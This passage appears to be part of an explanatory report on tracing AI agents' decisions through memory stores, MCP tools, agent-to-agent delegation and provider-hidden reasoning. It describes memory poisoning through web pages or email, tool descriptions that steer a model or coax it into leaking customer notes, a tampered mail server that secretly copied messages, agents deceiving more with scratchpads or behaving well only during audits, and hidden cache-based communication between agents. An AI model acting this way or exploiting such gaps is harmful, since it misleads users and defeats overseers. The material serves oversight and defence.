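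The old note scores much higher because the new one is partly about where she lives. If the harness gives the model only the best match, or only entries that score above 0.6, the model will follow a preference that Ortiz no longer has. An engineer who read the model's input would find nothing wrong. The mistake would be visible only in a log of the search or in the store itself.

The formula does not include an entry's age. Developers can add other signals. For example, Mem0's release notes describe a score that combines meaning, matching keywords and matching names, but none of these depends on age either.

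### Following an entry through a run

The model might not use an entry even when it is in the context. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) presents MemUse, a method for finding out what happened to each entry using only the record of a run. A recorder saves every request to the model, including memory text that the harness inserts but doesn't keep in its own history. MemUse takes the input in which an entry arrived and removes the entry's text, leaving everything else the agent could see at that moment.

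A second language model, the judge, compares the entry with that remainder to decide whether the entry was relevant to the task, accurate and new to the agent. It then checks whether the agent acted on the entry later in the run and, if so, whether the action helped, did harm or made no difference.

Deciding whether the agent acted on an entry is the hard part, and Xu and colleagues give the judge an example. An entry recommends that a function called fetch() should wait between retries. The agent receives the entry at step 6 and adds a delay at step 7. The verdict depends on what the agent had done at step 4:

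- If it had already planned to add a delay, the entry gets no credit.
- If it had only asked whether the retries needed a delay, the judge has to leave the entry's influence undetermined.
- If it had only printed the code, the entry gets the credit, even though a capable model could have thought of the delay by itself.

Under the last rule, the judge might well attribute the choice of the 10:40 to Ortiz's note, because nine o'clock appears nowhere else in the input. But the model may just tend to choose mid-morning flights because of its training. MemUse doesn't count this as a rival explanation, since the tendency isn't written anywhere.

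The method can also miss real influence. In the experiment by Bürger and colleagues, a patient's sex changed the diagnosis but did not appear among the reasons the model gave. A memory entry that influenced an agent in this way would leave no distinctive detail in the agent's actions, so the judge would find no use of it. Xu and colleagues define a verdict of no influence to mean that the judge couldn't establish that the entry was used, which is weaker than showing that it had no effect.

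Some harnesses insert the same entries before every model call, which complicates the count. MemUse treats identical copies as one delivery while an earlier copy is still visible. The judge can attribute actions to the entry until a newer delivery of the same item replaces it or the run ends, so it can detect when the agent acts on an entry much later.

### Eight thousand coding runs

Xu and colleagues applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. An agent has to write a fix for each problem, and tests check whether the fix works. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, went through all 500 problems in a fixed order four times without memory and four times with each of four memory configurations. This gave 2,000 runs without memory and 8,000 with it.

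MemGovern supplies a fixed collection of cards that summarise past discussions and repairs on GitHub. Mem0 starts empty and saves facts from each task for later ones. It ran in two configurations, one of which could also share memories across projects, but the agent never used that option. TencentDB Agent Memory builds up general principles and step-by-step procedures, and inserts lists of them into every model call.

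| | Problems solved | Relevant entries left unused | Entries acted on | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 73.0% | | | | |
| MemGovern | 73.4% | 51% | 112 | 84 | 10 |
| Mem0, with sharing | 72.7% | 80% | 121 | 86 | 2 |
| Mem0, without sharing | 72.8% | 77% | 160 | 108 | 2 |
| TencentDB | 72.7% | 75% | 321 | 143 | 2 |

All four memory configurations solved about as many problems as the agent did without memory. The largest difference was 0.4 percentage points, while the four runs without memory ranged from 71.8 to 75.0 per cent. Memory also raised the cost of a run, by 9 per cent with MemGovern and by 293 per cent with TencentDB.

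The judge's verdicts suggest why so little changed. Of the 172,194 entries it assessed, it considered only about 6,500 relevant, and the agent didn't use most of those. Many of the unused entries contained information the agent didn't already have, so redundancy doesn't fully explain why they went unused. Of the 714 entries the agent acted on, the judge found that 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference, and it couldn't tell for the other 213.

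Of the 383 runs in which a memory entry helped the agent, 89 (23.2 per cent) still failed. In one of these, the agent followed a card's advice to fix part of a bug but not its advice to fix the rest. Conversely, 5 of the 16 runs with a harmful entry succeeded. In one, a procedure for a different bug initially sent the agent to the wrong component. A few steps later, the agent reproduced the error, realised that the component had not caused it and fixed the right file.

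Changes in the result are also weak evidence that memory affected the agent. In 87 runs with memory, the agent failed a problem that it had solved all four times without it, and the judge found a harmful entry in only one of those runs. The judge may have missed memory's influence in some of the others, but chance is the simpler explanation, since two runs without memory also differed, with each solving about 18 problems that the other failed.

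An inaccurate entry isn't always harmful. Ten entries made claims that the evidence contradicted but still helped, for example because testing a wrong fix exposed the real cause. Of the 16 entries that did harm, the evidence contradicted only 3, and 5 others were irrelevant advice that the agent followed. An engineer who checked only whether Ortiz's notes were true could therefore miss the one that caused trouble.

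These figures depend heavily on the judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose verdicts nobody has compared with those of human readers. Before accepting an answer, a program checked that the judge had opened the evidence it needed, but couldn't check whether the judge had interpreted it correctly. The judge was also shown the correct solution to each problem, but not whether the agent's fix had passed. MemUse doesn't require the correct solution, but the judge might do worse without it, and an engineer with a new failure wouldn't have one.

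MemGovern had a different advantage, because some of its cards came from discussions of the same problems used in the test. Three such cards account for 7 of its 84 helpful entries. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how common this overlap was across the whole collection.

The study's most important limitation is that it is observational. The judge can identify an action that matches a memory entry, but only a second run without that entry could show whether the agent would have acted differently.

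### Running the task with and without a memory

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) compared web-browsing agents with and without a short memory in the context, on the same task and from the same starting point. The models always chose the most likely next token, so any difference between two runs came from the memory. Some memories gave good advice, and others gave plausible but wrong advice that named real buttons on the site. As a control, they also tested memories from a different task on the same site.

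One study divides a memory's effect on an agent into three parts. Entry is whether the memory changes the first action it can affect, propagation is whether that change carries on into later actions, and recovery is whether the agent returns to its original course. To separate these, the researchers showed the agent the memory only at the first step, at every step, or only after a few actions.

On 77 tasks from WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, five models followed the wrong advice at the first step between 63 and 72 per cent of the time. A judging model decided whether they had. For the tasks on which a model complied, the researchers calculated how much the memory had cost it:

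```
damage = average of (success without memory - success with memory)
         over the tasks where the model complied
```

Qwen3.5-27B complied with the bad advice in its memory on 51 tasks. It solved 49.0 per cent of these without the memory and 23.5 per cent with it, a drop of 25.5 points. For the small Gemma-4-E4B, success fell only from 23.4 to 21.3 per cent, which could easily be chance. Stronger models follow bad advice about as often as weaker ones but lose more when they do, which Chen and colleagues call the compliance trap. Some of the difference arises because a model that solves a quarter of its tasks can lose fewer points than one that solves half.

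They had also chosen the 77 tasks because giving an agent a memory changed the results, which may exaggerate the effect. So they built a second set of 231 tasks, each with a tempting wrong route, and finalised the memories before testing any model. Without memory, Qwen3.5-27B solved 22.5 per cent of these. Good advice at every step raised this by 30.7 percentage points, wrong advice lowered it by 21.2, and advice from another task changed it by only 1.3. The effect therefore came from the memory's content rather than the extra text.

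When wrong advice led the two Qwen models away from the path they took without memory, they returned to that path in only 7 to 15 per cent of cases, compared with 27 to 42 per cent after good advice. Adding a warning to verify the memory before acting reduced the damage from wrong advice by 17.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B, but it also reduced the gain from good advice by 11.0 points. Trying each task without memory first and supplying the good advice only after a failure worked better.

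Xu and colleagues found 16 harmful entries among 172,194, while the models in Chen and colleagues' tests followed bad advice about two times out of three. Both findings can be true because Chen and colleagues wrote their bad memories to be relevant, believable and easy to act on, and delivered them every time, whereas most entries in the coding runs were irrelevant to the task. An airline with a well-kept store might rarely see a harmful entry and still have an agent that follows one when it appears. Chen and colleagues tested only web browsing, so it's unclear how far their percentages apply to other work.

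Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, use reruns to decide what to do with a harmful memory. They replay a task for a whole team of agents, once with a single memory and once with none, and compare the scores. If the memory lowered the score, a language model diagnoses why. If the rule in the memory is faulty, the system tries to repair it and tests the repair on earlier tasks. If the rule is sound but doesn't fit the situation, the system leaves it unchanged and records when not to use it.

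In Ortiz's case, this comparison would distinguish a note that was never true from one that applies to holidays but not to business trips. But it measures the effect of each memory on its own, and the original agent may have had several that interacted. If two notes in the airline's store both favoured later flights, the test might identify each as the cause when either would have been enough.

### Where an entry came from

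To trace the extra $85 back through the store, the engineer needs a record of each entry's history. At a minimum, the record would identify the message or tool result behind the entry and the session in which the model wrote it. Ideally, it would also include every later version of the entry and show each time a model received it.

Xu and colleagues kept such a history for their runs. All 194 of Mem0's helpful entries came from earlier tasks in the same run, and so did 138 of TencentDB's 143. The median gap between writing an entry and benefiting from it ranged from 19 to 53 tasks, depending on the configuration. About a fifth of the helpful entries came from failed attempts, so a developer who kept only the lessons of successful attempts would lose some useful ones.

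A harmful entry could presumably remain dormant just as long. One MemGovern card did harm on the same problem in all four runs. Xu and colleagues traced it to a proposed fix for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The card preserved the fix's idea of removing some code, which the developers eventually decided to keep and correct instead. Nobody could have learned that from a single run, but the history identified the card that needed revising.

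Entries can also lead to other entries. The spring note may have led the agent to book the 10:40 and then to save its note about paying extra for mid-morning flights. If Ortiz corrects the spring note, the newer one remains and may lead to another expensive booking, which the agent could take as further evidence of her preference. Unless the store records where each note came from, the two look like independent observations that agree.

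*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, also applies the distinction between causing and supporting an action to memories, and points out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The airline would want to record both whether the newer note causes an action and whether it supports that action, since the note may well influence the next booking but is based only on the agent's own earlier choice.

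Attackers can exploit the delay between saving a memory and using it. Suppose an agent reads a web page or email containing a false statement about its user, and the model that extracts memories saves the statement as a fact. That session may end without harm. Weeks later, the harness retrieves the entry for another task. The page or email is no longer in the context, and the entry looks like any other. An engineer who examined only the later session would find the false entry but not its source, and the operator might no longer have the earlier session's log.

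### Memory as a way to watch an agent

Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks memory could help people supervise agents but could also make agents more dangerous. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) is about episodic memory, which is memory of particular events the agent took part in. "Prefers not to fly before 9 a.m." is a fact, while a record that Ortiz asked for a later flight on one trip in April, and that the agent then rebooked her, is an episode. The episode would be more useful to the airline's engineer because it keeps the circumstances that the fact leaves out.

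He argues for episodic memory because people can't watch everything that agents do. They will have to rely on agents to remember and report their actions, and explaining an action first requires an accurate history. He also thinks episodic memory could help people control agents. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public information online, but not its own past. If that past is kept in a separate store, people can decide which parts of it the agent sees.

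The same ability could help an agent deceive people, because a long deception requires the agent to keep track of what it has done and what it has told others. DeChant cites a simulation in which GPT-4 came under pressure to break the law. It deceived people about three times as often with a scratchpad for its reasoning as without one. He notes that a scratchpad is only a crude form of memory. The model is also now old.

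He also worries about privacy, since someone could use a household robot's memories to spy on the rest of the family. An agent might also remember when safety audits usually take place and behave well only then. Nobody can predict what an agent will learn from its experiences. In one of his examples, a robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When it later has to bake cookies, it goes to the neighbour's apartment for sugar without asking, because it didn't understand that its owner had permission.

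DeChant proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Memories should be in a form that users can separate from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

A store of plain sentences meets the first three principles fairly well. The embeddings in a vector index aren't readable, but the sentences stored beside them are. The fourth principle conflicts with the way many agents work. MemGPT, for example, relies on the model to manage its own memory. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, Mem0 gave the agent a tool for updating and deleting entries, so the promise that nothing gets overwritten applies only to the automatic extraction.

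DeChant accepts that an agent has to shape a memory when it first records it, but wants the memory left unchanged afterwards. Otherwise, an agent whose reward depends on its own account of its work might improve the account instead of the work. Leaving the memory unchanged wouldn't have helped with Ortiz's note, which was misleading from the start. Even an unalterable memory is the agent's own version of events, so it has the same weakness as an agent's log.

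### What users can inspect and delete

Users of consumer assistants have some of the control that DeChant wants. Someone who runs OpenClaw can open MEMORY.md and change any line. By 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT could read a list of saved memories in the settings and delete them one at a time. But ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations, and the list didn't include everything it might take from them. Users also can't tell from such a list which entries affected a particular answer.

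Ortiz is in a weaker position because the store belongs to the airline. She can see her notes only if the airline has built a page for them, and she may not know they exist. If she found and deleted the note about early flights, the agent would stop receiving it, but the newer note would stay unless she deleted it too. Deleting notes might also destroy the evidence that could explain her $85. The airline could keep a copy for investigations that the agent can't access, but it would still hold information she had asked it to forget.

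## What passes between an agent, its tools and other agents

The airline controls Ortiz's notes only while they stay in its own store. If the agent copies a note into a request to another company, that company has it too, and deleting the original won't delete the copy. The agent also receives text from outside, which can change what it does next.

In the rebooking, the airline ran the tools itself, so its engineer could trace a call to update_reservation_flights into the database. But many agents use tools that somebody else runs. Suppose the airline hands its reservations to a booking company, which offers the same tools over the internet and charges cards through a payment company. The agent still writes the same call for the 10:40, but no single company can see everything that happens as a result.

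### How MCP connects an agent to a tool

The two companies could connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent, here the airline's harness. For each outside service, the host creates a client, which exchanges messages with exactly one server. The server provides the tools, and can be a program on the airline's own computer or, as here, a service on another company's machines.

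The full conversation stays with the host. By design, a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the rest or look into other servers. The booking company would get a reservation number and a flight, but not Ortiz's message about her meeting. This protects her privacy, but it also means the booking company can't explain why the agent picked the 10:40.

Until July 2026, a server could link several calls through a session that the model never saw. Each request must now include everything the server needs to process it. If the booking company wants to hold a seat while the agent checks something else, it returns an identifier for the hold, and the model includes that identifier in its next call. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the change and prefers the new arrangement partly because the model can see the identifier. The transcript now also shows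 the link between the two calls, which helps the engineer a little. Older connections will remain in use for a while, since the official TypeScript library keeps using the earlier protocol unless a developer chooses the new one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. When a remote server requires it, the client's first request fails, and the reply shows where to ask for access. The client opens a browser page where a person logs in and approves the access. An authorisation server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to every later request. The token can be limited to certain kinds of action, such as reading reservations without changing them. The booking company must reject any token meant for a different server.

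At the airline, the person at the browser may have been an engineer who set up the connection months ago. If so, the token shows that the airline allowed this software to change reservations, but not that Ortiz asked for this change.

### One call from start to finish

Before the agent can use the booking company's tools, the client sends the server a request called tools/list. The server replies with a list in which each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the arguments that the tool takes. Shortened, one entry might read:

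```
name:         update_reservation_flights
description:  "Changes the flights in a reservation and charges
               or refunds the difference in fare."
inputSchema:  reservation_id (text), flights (list), payment_id (text)
```

The harness copies this entry into the model's input. After the search, the model writes a call:

```
{"name": "update_reservation_flights",
 "arguments": {"reservation_id": "LO4821",
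               "flights": [{"number": "BD212", "date": "2026-10-15"}],
               "payment_id": "card_on_file"}}
```

The harness parses the call and can check it against the schema. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the application show the user the arguments before sending them, and that a person always be able to refuse a call. An airline that wants its agent to work unattended may well ignore both. The client then adds an ID, the protocol version and the token, and sends the request. Since July, the tool's name also has to appear in the headers, the outer part of a web request, so that a gateway between the companies can route the request without reading the message inside.

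The booking company's server checks the arguments, changes the reservation and sends the payment company a request for $85. The airline sees only the text that comes back, such as "Reservation LO4821 updated. $85.00 charged to card on file." The harness adds this text to the context so that the model can write to Ortiz.

That text is only the booking company's account of its own work. A server can also return the result in a fixed format, which lets the client check for missing fields and wrong types, but a false statement in the right format would pass. If the server reported success without changing the reservation, the airline's log would show a successful booking. The agent could then call get_reservation_details to check, but the answer would come from the same company.

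Tools also report failures as text, marked as errors, so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. Suppose the payment company charges Ortiz's card, its reply gets lost, and the booking company reports a failure. The model may repeat the call, and Ortiz may pay twice. The airline's log would then show one failed call and one successful call, while the payment company's log would show two charges.

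| Stage | The airline | The booking company | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description enters the context | Sees the full text | Wrote the text | The model's provider sees it |
| The model writes the call | Sees the call and any reasoning the provider returns | Sees nothing | The provider can see all the text |
| The harness sends the request | Sees all of it | Sees the arguments and the token | A gateway sees at least the tool's name |
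| The service acts | Sees nothing | Sees its own work | The payment company sees a charge |
| The result returns | Sees the text | Knows what it sent, but not how the model used it | The provider sees the text at the next call |

Some providers also run tools on their own servers, in which case the airline's harness doesn't send the request at all.

Anyone who sees a stage can log it, but few are required to. The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool use for audits, but it doesn't list logging among servers' security duties. MCP also lets servers send log messages to the client, though the July release deprecated this feature. It will work for at least another twelve months, but new software shouldn't adopt it.

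Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves an optional field for a trace identifier, a long number that the client can send with a call. Every company that handles the call can record the number in its own log, which makes it easier to match one company's log to another's. This helps the airline's engineer only if the booking company recorded the number and is willing to share its log.

### How a description can influence the model

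The booking company wrote the tool's description, but the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the airline's own policy. The model needs it there to learn what the tool does and when to call it. Nothing in the text distinguishes facts about the tool from suggestions about how to behave.

Suppose the description of the search tool ended with "Business travellers are usually happiest with mid-morning departures." That might also explain why the agent chose the 10:40 flight, and the booking company would profit from the choice if it earns commission on fares. Ortiz wouldn't see the sentence in the chat. The engineer would have to find it in the saved input, then remove it and run the agent again to test its effect, as with the note about early flights.

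A tool's provider can also use its description to request data. If the booking company added a "remarks" field and described it as the place for "anything known about the customer's preferences", the model might copy Ortiz's notes into it. MCP's separation between the conversation and the servers wouldn't prevent this, because the model itself would send out part of the conversation. The call would also pass the schema check, since the field accepts any text.

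All the tool descriptions sit in the same context, so a sentence in the description of a weather service could affect how the agent uses another company's booking tool. Tools can also be mixed up when two servers each offer one called "search". The servers' own names aren't guaranteed to be unique either, so the specification recommends that the harness add a prefix to tell such tools apart.

Servers can also attach annotations to a tool, such as a label marking it as read-only. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. A harness can ignore an annotation, but it can't reasonably withhold the description from a model that is supposed to use the tool. The airline can rewrite the description in its own words, but this takes work and must be repeated whenever the tool changes.

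### When a tool changes after approval

An engineer at the airline may have read and approved every tool description before connecting the agent, but that approval covers only the text as it stood then. When an MCP server's list of tools changes, the server should notify subscribed clients if it supports such notices. The notice doesn't include the changes, so the client has to fetch the list again to see them. The specification's rules on tools don't require anyone to approve the new version before the agent uses it.

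A list can also come with a limit on how long clients can reuse it before fetching a new copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example. By the next day, the agent could be following a sentence that nobody at the airline has read, even though the airline's own code hasn't changed.

Programmers have largely solved this problem for software libraries. The file that fixes their versions, called a lock file, usually also holds a hash of each library, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If one character of the library changes, the fingerprint changes too, and the installer rejects the file. A new version gets in only when somebody updates the lock file. The harness could treat descriptions in a similar way:

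```
on the day of the review:
    approved = hash(name + description + schema)

whenever the list arrives:
    if hash(name + description + schema) != approved:
        block the tool and ask for a new review
```

This would catch any change to the text, even a corrected typo, so somebody would have to be available to review each one. It would miss changes to the service behind the text, because the booking company can rewrite its service overnight without changing the description. A pinned library runs the same code every time because that code is on the airline's machines. If a server runs on the airline's own computer, the airline can pin the server's program, but not any remote service it calls.

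In September 2025, the firm Koi Security reported a case in which pinning would have helped. A developer had published an MCP server that let agents send email through a commercial mail service. Early versions worked as promised, but a later one contained an extra line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Users whose systems automatically fetched the latest version received the altered code.

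An agent's log would have looked normal, with an ordinary call, the right recipient and a reply that the message had been sent. A fingerprint of the tool's description would not have revealed the extra line of code either, if the developer had left the description unchanged. Because the line was in the program that users downloaded, a lock file that held the server at an earlier version would have kept it out. If the developer had run the server remotely, users could not have pinned its version or read its code.

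### Why a service may not know that an agent is calling

The booking company also sees only part of what happens. An MCP request has an optional field for the client's name and version. The client fills it in and the protocol doesn't verify it, so servers shouldn't rely on it for security decisions. Even an accurate entry identifies only the software. The request could look exactly the same whether the model wrote it or an airline employee pressed a button in the same application.

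The token may not show that an agent acted. If Ortiz had logged in herself and let an agent act for her, the token would represent her, and the booking company's log might read as though she had moved her own flight. In a roadmap, the protocol's maintainers acknowledge that authorisation under MCP "assumes a person with a browser at consent time" (Model Context Protocol, 2026), while the caller is increasingly an agent acting for somebody who isn't there. Many existing servers rely on API keys, which work like passwords for programs, and somebody has to paste them into the settings. The maintainers want a standard way for an agent to present its own identity or show whose authority it is using. They are also discussing a way to certify that a human is present. The next version of the specification is due in March 2027, but they don't promise in the roadmap that it will include any of this.

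The payment company knows even less. The specification forbids the booking company to pass on the airline's token, so the booking company has to use its own credentials. The rule is sensible because otherwise any company that received a token could try it elsewhere. But it means the payment company's log will list the booking company as the caller and probably contain nothing about the agent.

Agents that operate a web browser are harder still to recognise, because they load the same pages and press the same buttons as people. Agents that use an interface built for them are easier to count. In the announcement of the July release, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, reports that agents now make nearly 20 per cent of its monthly interactive queries. Presumably the company can tell because many of them use its MCP server. Identifiers for agents, which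 Chan and colleagues assess, would also help if callers used them honestly.

### What the available tools can do

Knowing who is calling a service matters more when the caller can change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines how many tools allow this. Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery. Removing duplicates and false matches left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

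He used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. On the test airline, search_direct_flight would count as perception and update_reservation_flights as action. Fourteen people each checked 100 of the model's decisions and agreed with 81 per cent of them.

Stein's best-known result is that the share of action tools rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. This is a share of downloads. Among the tools that developers have published, just over a third are action tools:

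| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Tools of any kind for open-ended settings, such as the web | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Download counts were available for only 3,854 of the servers. Each download is an installation, which might lead to thousands of calls or none, and it includes every tool in the package, even those the agent never uses. Remote servers like the booking company's and the connections built into chat products don't have to be downloaded. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. He compared them with Smithery's own counts of use, which include some remote servers. Tools for software and other computer work made up 80 per cent of use on Smithery and 90 per cent of downloads, so the download figures lean somewhat towards programmers.

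The rise is good evidence that developers' interest has moved towards tools that act, but it doesn't show that 65 per cent of agents' calls change something. A programming agent that reads ten files for every one it edits makes mostly perception calls, whatever tools it has installed.

Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Calls to these tools are harder to follow in a log. A call to update_reservation_flights shows roughly what the agent was trying to do, while a click at some position on a web page shows very little unless somebody also saved the page.

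The people who publish a server may not have written all of it. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. He looked for explicit traces, such as a line in the project's history that names Claude Code as co-author, so he probably missed some cases. However, one trace was enough for a server to count, so the figures don't show how much of each server the AI wrote. The study also examined each server only once, so it can't be used to estimate how often descriptions change after people have approved them.

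### Agents that keep their workings private

An agent can also hand work to another agent. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is a common standard for doing this across companies. Each agent publishes an agent card, a short file that lists its skills, address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a message. If the work takes time, the receiving agent opens a task with an identifier and a status, such as "working", "input required" or "completed". It then returns the results, which the protocol calls artifacts.

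Suppose Ortiz also has a hotel room in Denver. The airline's agent sends the hotel chain's agent a message: "Move Lena Ortiz's stay from Tuesday to Thursday." A minute later, the task is complete and the artifact reads, "Stay moved. The new total is $40 higher."

The protocol is designed to let the two agents cooperate without showing each other their memory, plans or tools. The hotel chain may not want the airline to learn how it sets prices, and its agent's memory probably contains information about other guests. This separation also lets either company replace its model or rewrite its harness without consulting the other.

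This makes the $40 even harder for the airline's engineer to explain than the $85. The hotel's agent may have picked a more expensive room because of an old note in its own memory store, but the airline has only the request, the changes in status and the reply. The engineer can't remove the note and run the hotel's agent again. If the hotel's agent passed part of the job to a third agent, the airline may not know that the third agent exists. But the airline can establish whether its own agent asked for the right day, because it can save and read the messages between its agent and the hotel's.

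A company can depend on hidden agents without using Agent2Agent. The result of an MCP call looks the same whether ordinary code or another model produced it, so the booking company could replace its server's code with an agent and the airline might never notice.

People who approve an agent's actions may also not see what other agents will do as a result. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe an approval screen that shows the first agent's general aim but not that a second agent will call a payment service and a third will alter a financial database. They drafted their catalogue of threats with generative AI and had a specialist review it, so it lists what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does.

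There have been fairly few experiments on what passes between an agent, its tools and other agents. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 in which researchers attacked real agents and published materials such as code or data. Most of the evidence came from single agents, with less from complex groups of agents. The reviewers note that this describes the studies they selected and may not hold for the whole field.

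### Agents that exchange numbers instead of text

The airline can at least read what its agent and the hotel's agent wrote to each other. Agents could also communicate through the numbers inside their networks. For example, one agent could share part of its cache of keys and values from earlier tokens. The receiving agent could then continue as though it had processed the text itself, which would save time when many copies of one model work together.

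A cache can also hold far more than the text it came from. Take a model that chooses each token from 131,072 possibilities and stores 2,000 numbers of 16 bits for it in each of 100 layers:

```
one token of text       log₂(131,072)       =        17 bits
its entry in the cache  100 × 2,000 × 16    = 3,200,000 bits
```

Much of the larger figure is probably redundant, so it is only an upper limit on what could pass between the agents. But a person who read the text couldn't tell what else the numbers contained. Saving the numbers wouldn't help much, since people can't read a cache.

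Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026) asks AI companies to disclose such designs. Companies would report whether their agents communicate in internal numbers, whether they keep shared memories in that form, and whether one agent receives parts of another's cache. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally.

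Redwood suggests that companies could also report opaque serial depth for a group of agents working together. If ten agents each ran a model with a depth of 8,600 and passed its final internal state to the next agent as input, the group's opaque serial depth would be about 86,000 hidden steps.

This measure could miss communication through a shared cache. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads the keys and values that the same layer computed for earlier tokens. If the second agent's layers read the first agent's cache in the same way, a path that starts in the first agent's tenth layer continues from the second agent's tenth layer, so the longest path hardly grows even though a great deal of information could pass between them. Redwood therefore calls depth an incomplete measure of communication between agents and asks for a description of the design as well.

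Redwood also wants companies to test whether their models can learn to communicate in ways that are hard to monitor, and to let outside experts check the results. The experts might be able to do this without seeing a model's design, if they can interview employees and employees have a way to report false statements to them. That would make the scheme easier for companies to accept, but it would depend on finding employees who know the whole design and are willing to talk. Redwood concedes that companies would have to give up some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies it.

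The proposal describes companies as beginning to explore these architectures but doesn't identify any product in which agents already communicate this way. Disclosure would tell a customer such as the airline that even a complete log of its agents' messages might not include everything they had told each other, but it wouldn't make the exchanged numbers readable.

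## What model providers withhold from those who run agents

For most agents, the model is also an outside service. The airline can save every message between its agent and the hotel's, but the model that makes its agent's choices runs on a provider's servers. The provider sends back some data that the airline can store but can't read.

### What comes back from a rented model

Anthropic used to return more of its models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Most of Anthropic's newer models return an empty field unless the customer asks for a summary. No setting returns the full text, according to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*.

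A second model writes the summary, so if the airline rents a Claude model, the sentence saying that the 10:40 lands comfortably before the meeting may be the second model's wording. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the "key ideas" of the reasoning, but a passing mention of Ortiz's note may not have counted as one. If the summary doesn't mention the note, an engineer can't tell which of the two models left it out, and even the full reasoning might not have been faithful. Asking the agent to repeat its reasoning in its reply may not help, because several recent Claude models can refuse such requests, with the label "reasoning_extraction".

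OpenAI doesn't return the text of its models' reasoning either, but it does report how many tokens the reasoning took. According to an earlier version of its guide *Reasoning models*, from the time of GPT-5.5, customers can get a summary if they ask for one and the model supports it.

As in Codex, the harness also receives the reasoning as an encrypted block, which it must send back with later requests. When OpenAI compacts a conversation on its own servers, it returns the result encrypted too. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar object for the Grok models.

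| | Provider | What the customer gets | What the customer doesn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Anthropic | A summary, on most newer models only on request | The full text |
| Reasoning | OpenAI | The number of tokens, and a summary of some models' reasoning on request | The full text |
| Reasoning saved for later calls | Both | An encrypted block | The key |
| Conversation compacted by the provider | OpenAI, xAI | An encrypted object | A readable version |
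| Code run on the provider's servers | OpenAI | A temporary container for programs and files | The container's contents after it expires |
| Stored responses | OpenAI | At least 30 days of storage by default | A guaranteed copy after that |
| Model version | OpenAI | A dated name for some models, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | Proof that this version wrote the answer |

If the airline asks for a dated version of a model and records the name, its engineer will at least know, when the model changes, whether two bookings were supposed to come from the same version.

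### Input that the airline can't read

The encrypted reasoning affects what the model does next, because when the harness sends the block back, the provider's server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning into the model's input. An engineer can't edit the block to test how different reasoning would change the model's behavior. On Anthropic's service, the server also ignores any text that a customer writes into the empty field beside the block.

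OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 normally received no reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models receive it by default if either the harness or OpenAI has stored it. If Ortiz came back after an hour to ask why she got the 10:40, the model could use the reasoning it wrote when it chose the flight. This also prevents the failure in the Hangman experiment, where the host lost its secret word. But the airline can no longer read all of the model's input, so even a perfect log of what the harness sent would have a gap.

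What the model receives can also change without an error message. Suppose the airline switched from a GPT-5.5 model to a GPT-5.6 one between Ortiz's two messages. OpenAI's server would leave out the earlier reasoning, even if the airline had asked to keep it, because reasoning carries over only within a family of models. On Anthropic's service, a harness that turns reasoning on or off between a tool call and its result gets no reasoning for that request. The server may also remove earlier reasoning that no longer fits the conversation. Anthropic advises customers to check whether the reply contains reasoning blocks.

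Compaction on the provider's servers causes a bigger problem, because engineers may not be able to read the result. When the agent moved Ortiz's Chicago flight, an engineer could read the written summary and see that her sentence about her sister was missing. OpenAI describes its compacted object as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". If the agent had used that object instead, the engineer would have the original request and the wrong booking, but couldn't check whether the request had survived compaction.

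The engineer could still rerun the last call several times with Ortiz's sentence added and several times without it. If the agent left the Chicago flight alone only when the sentence was there, compaction had probably dropped the sentence or weakened it too much to affect the agent.

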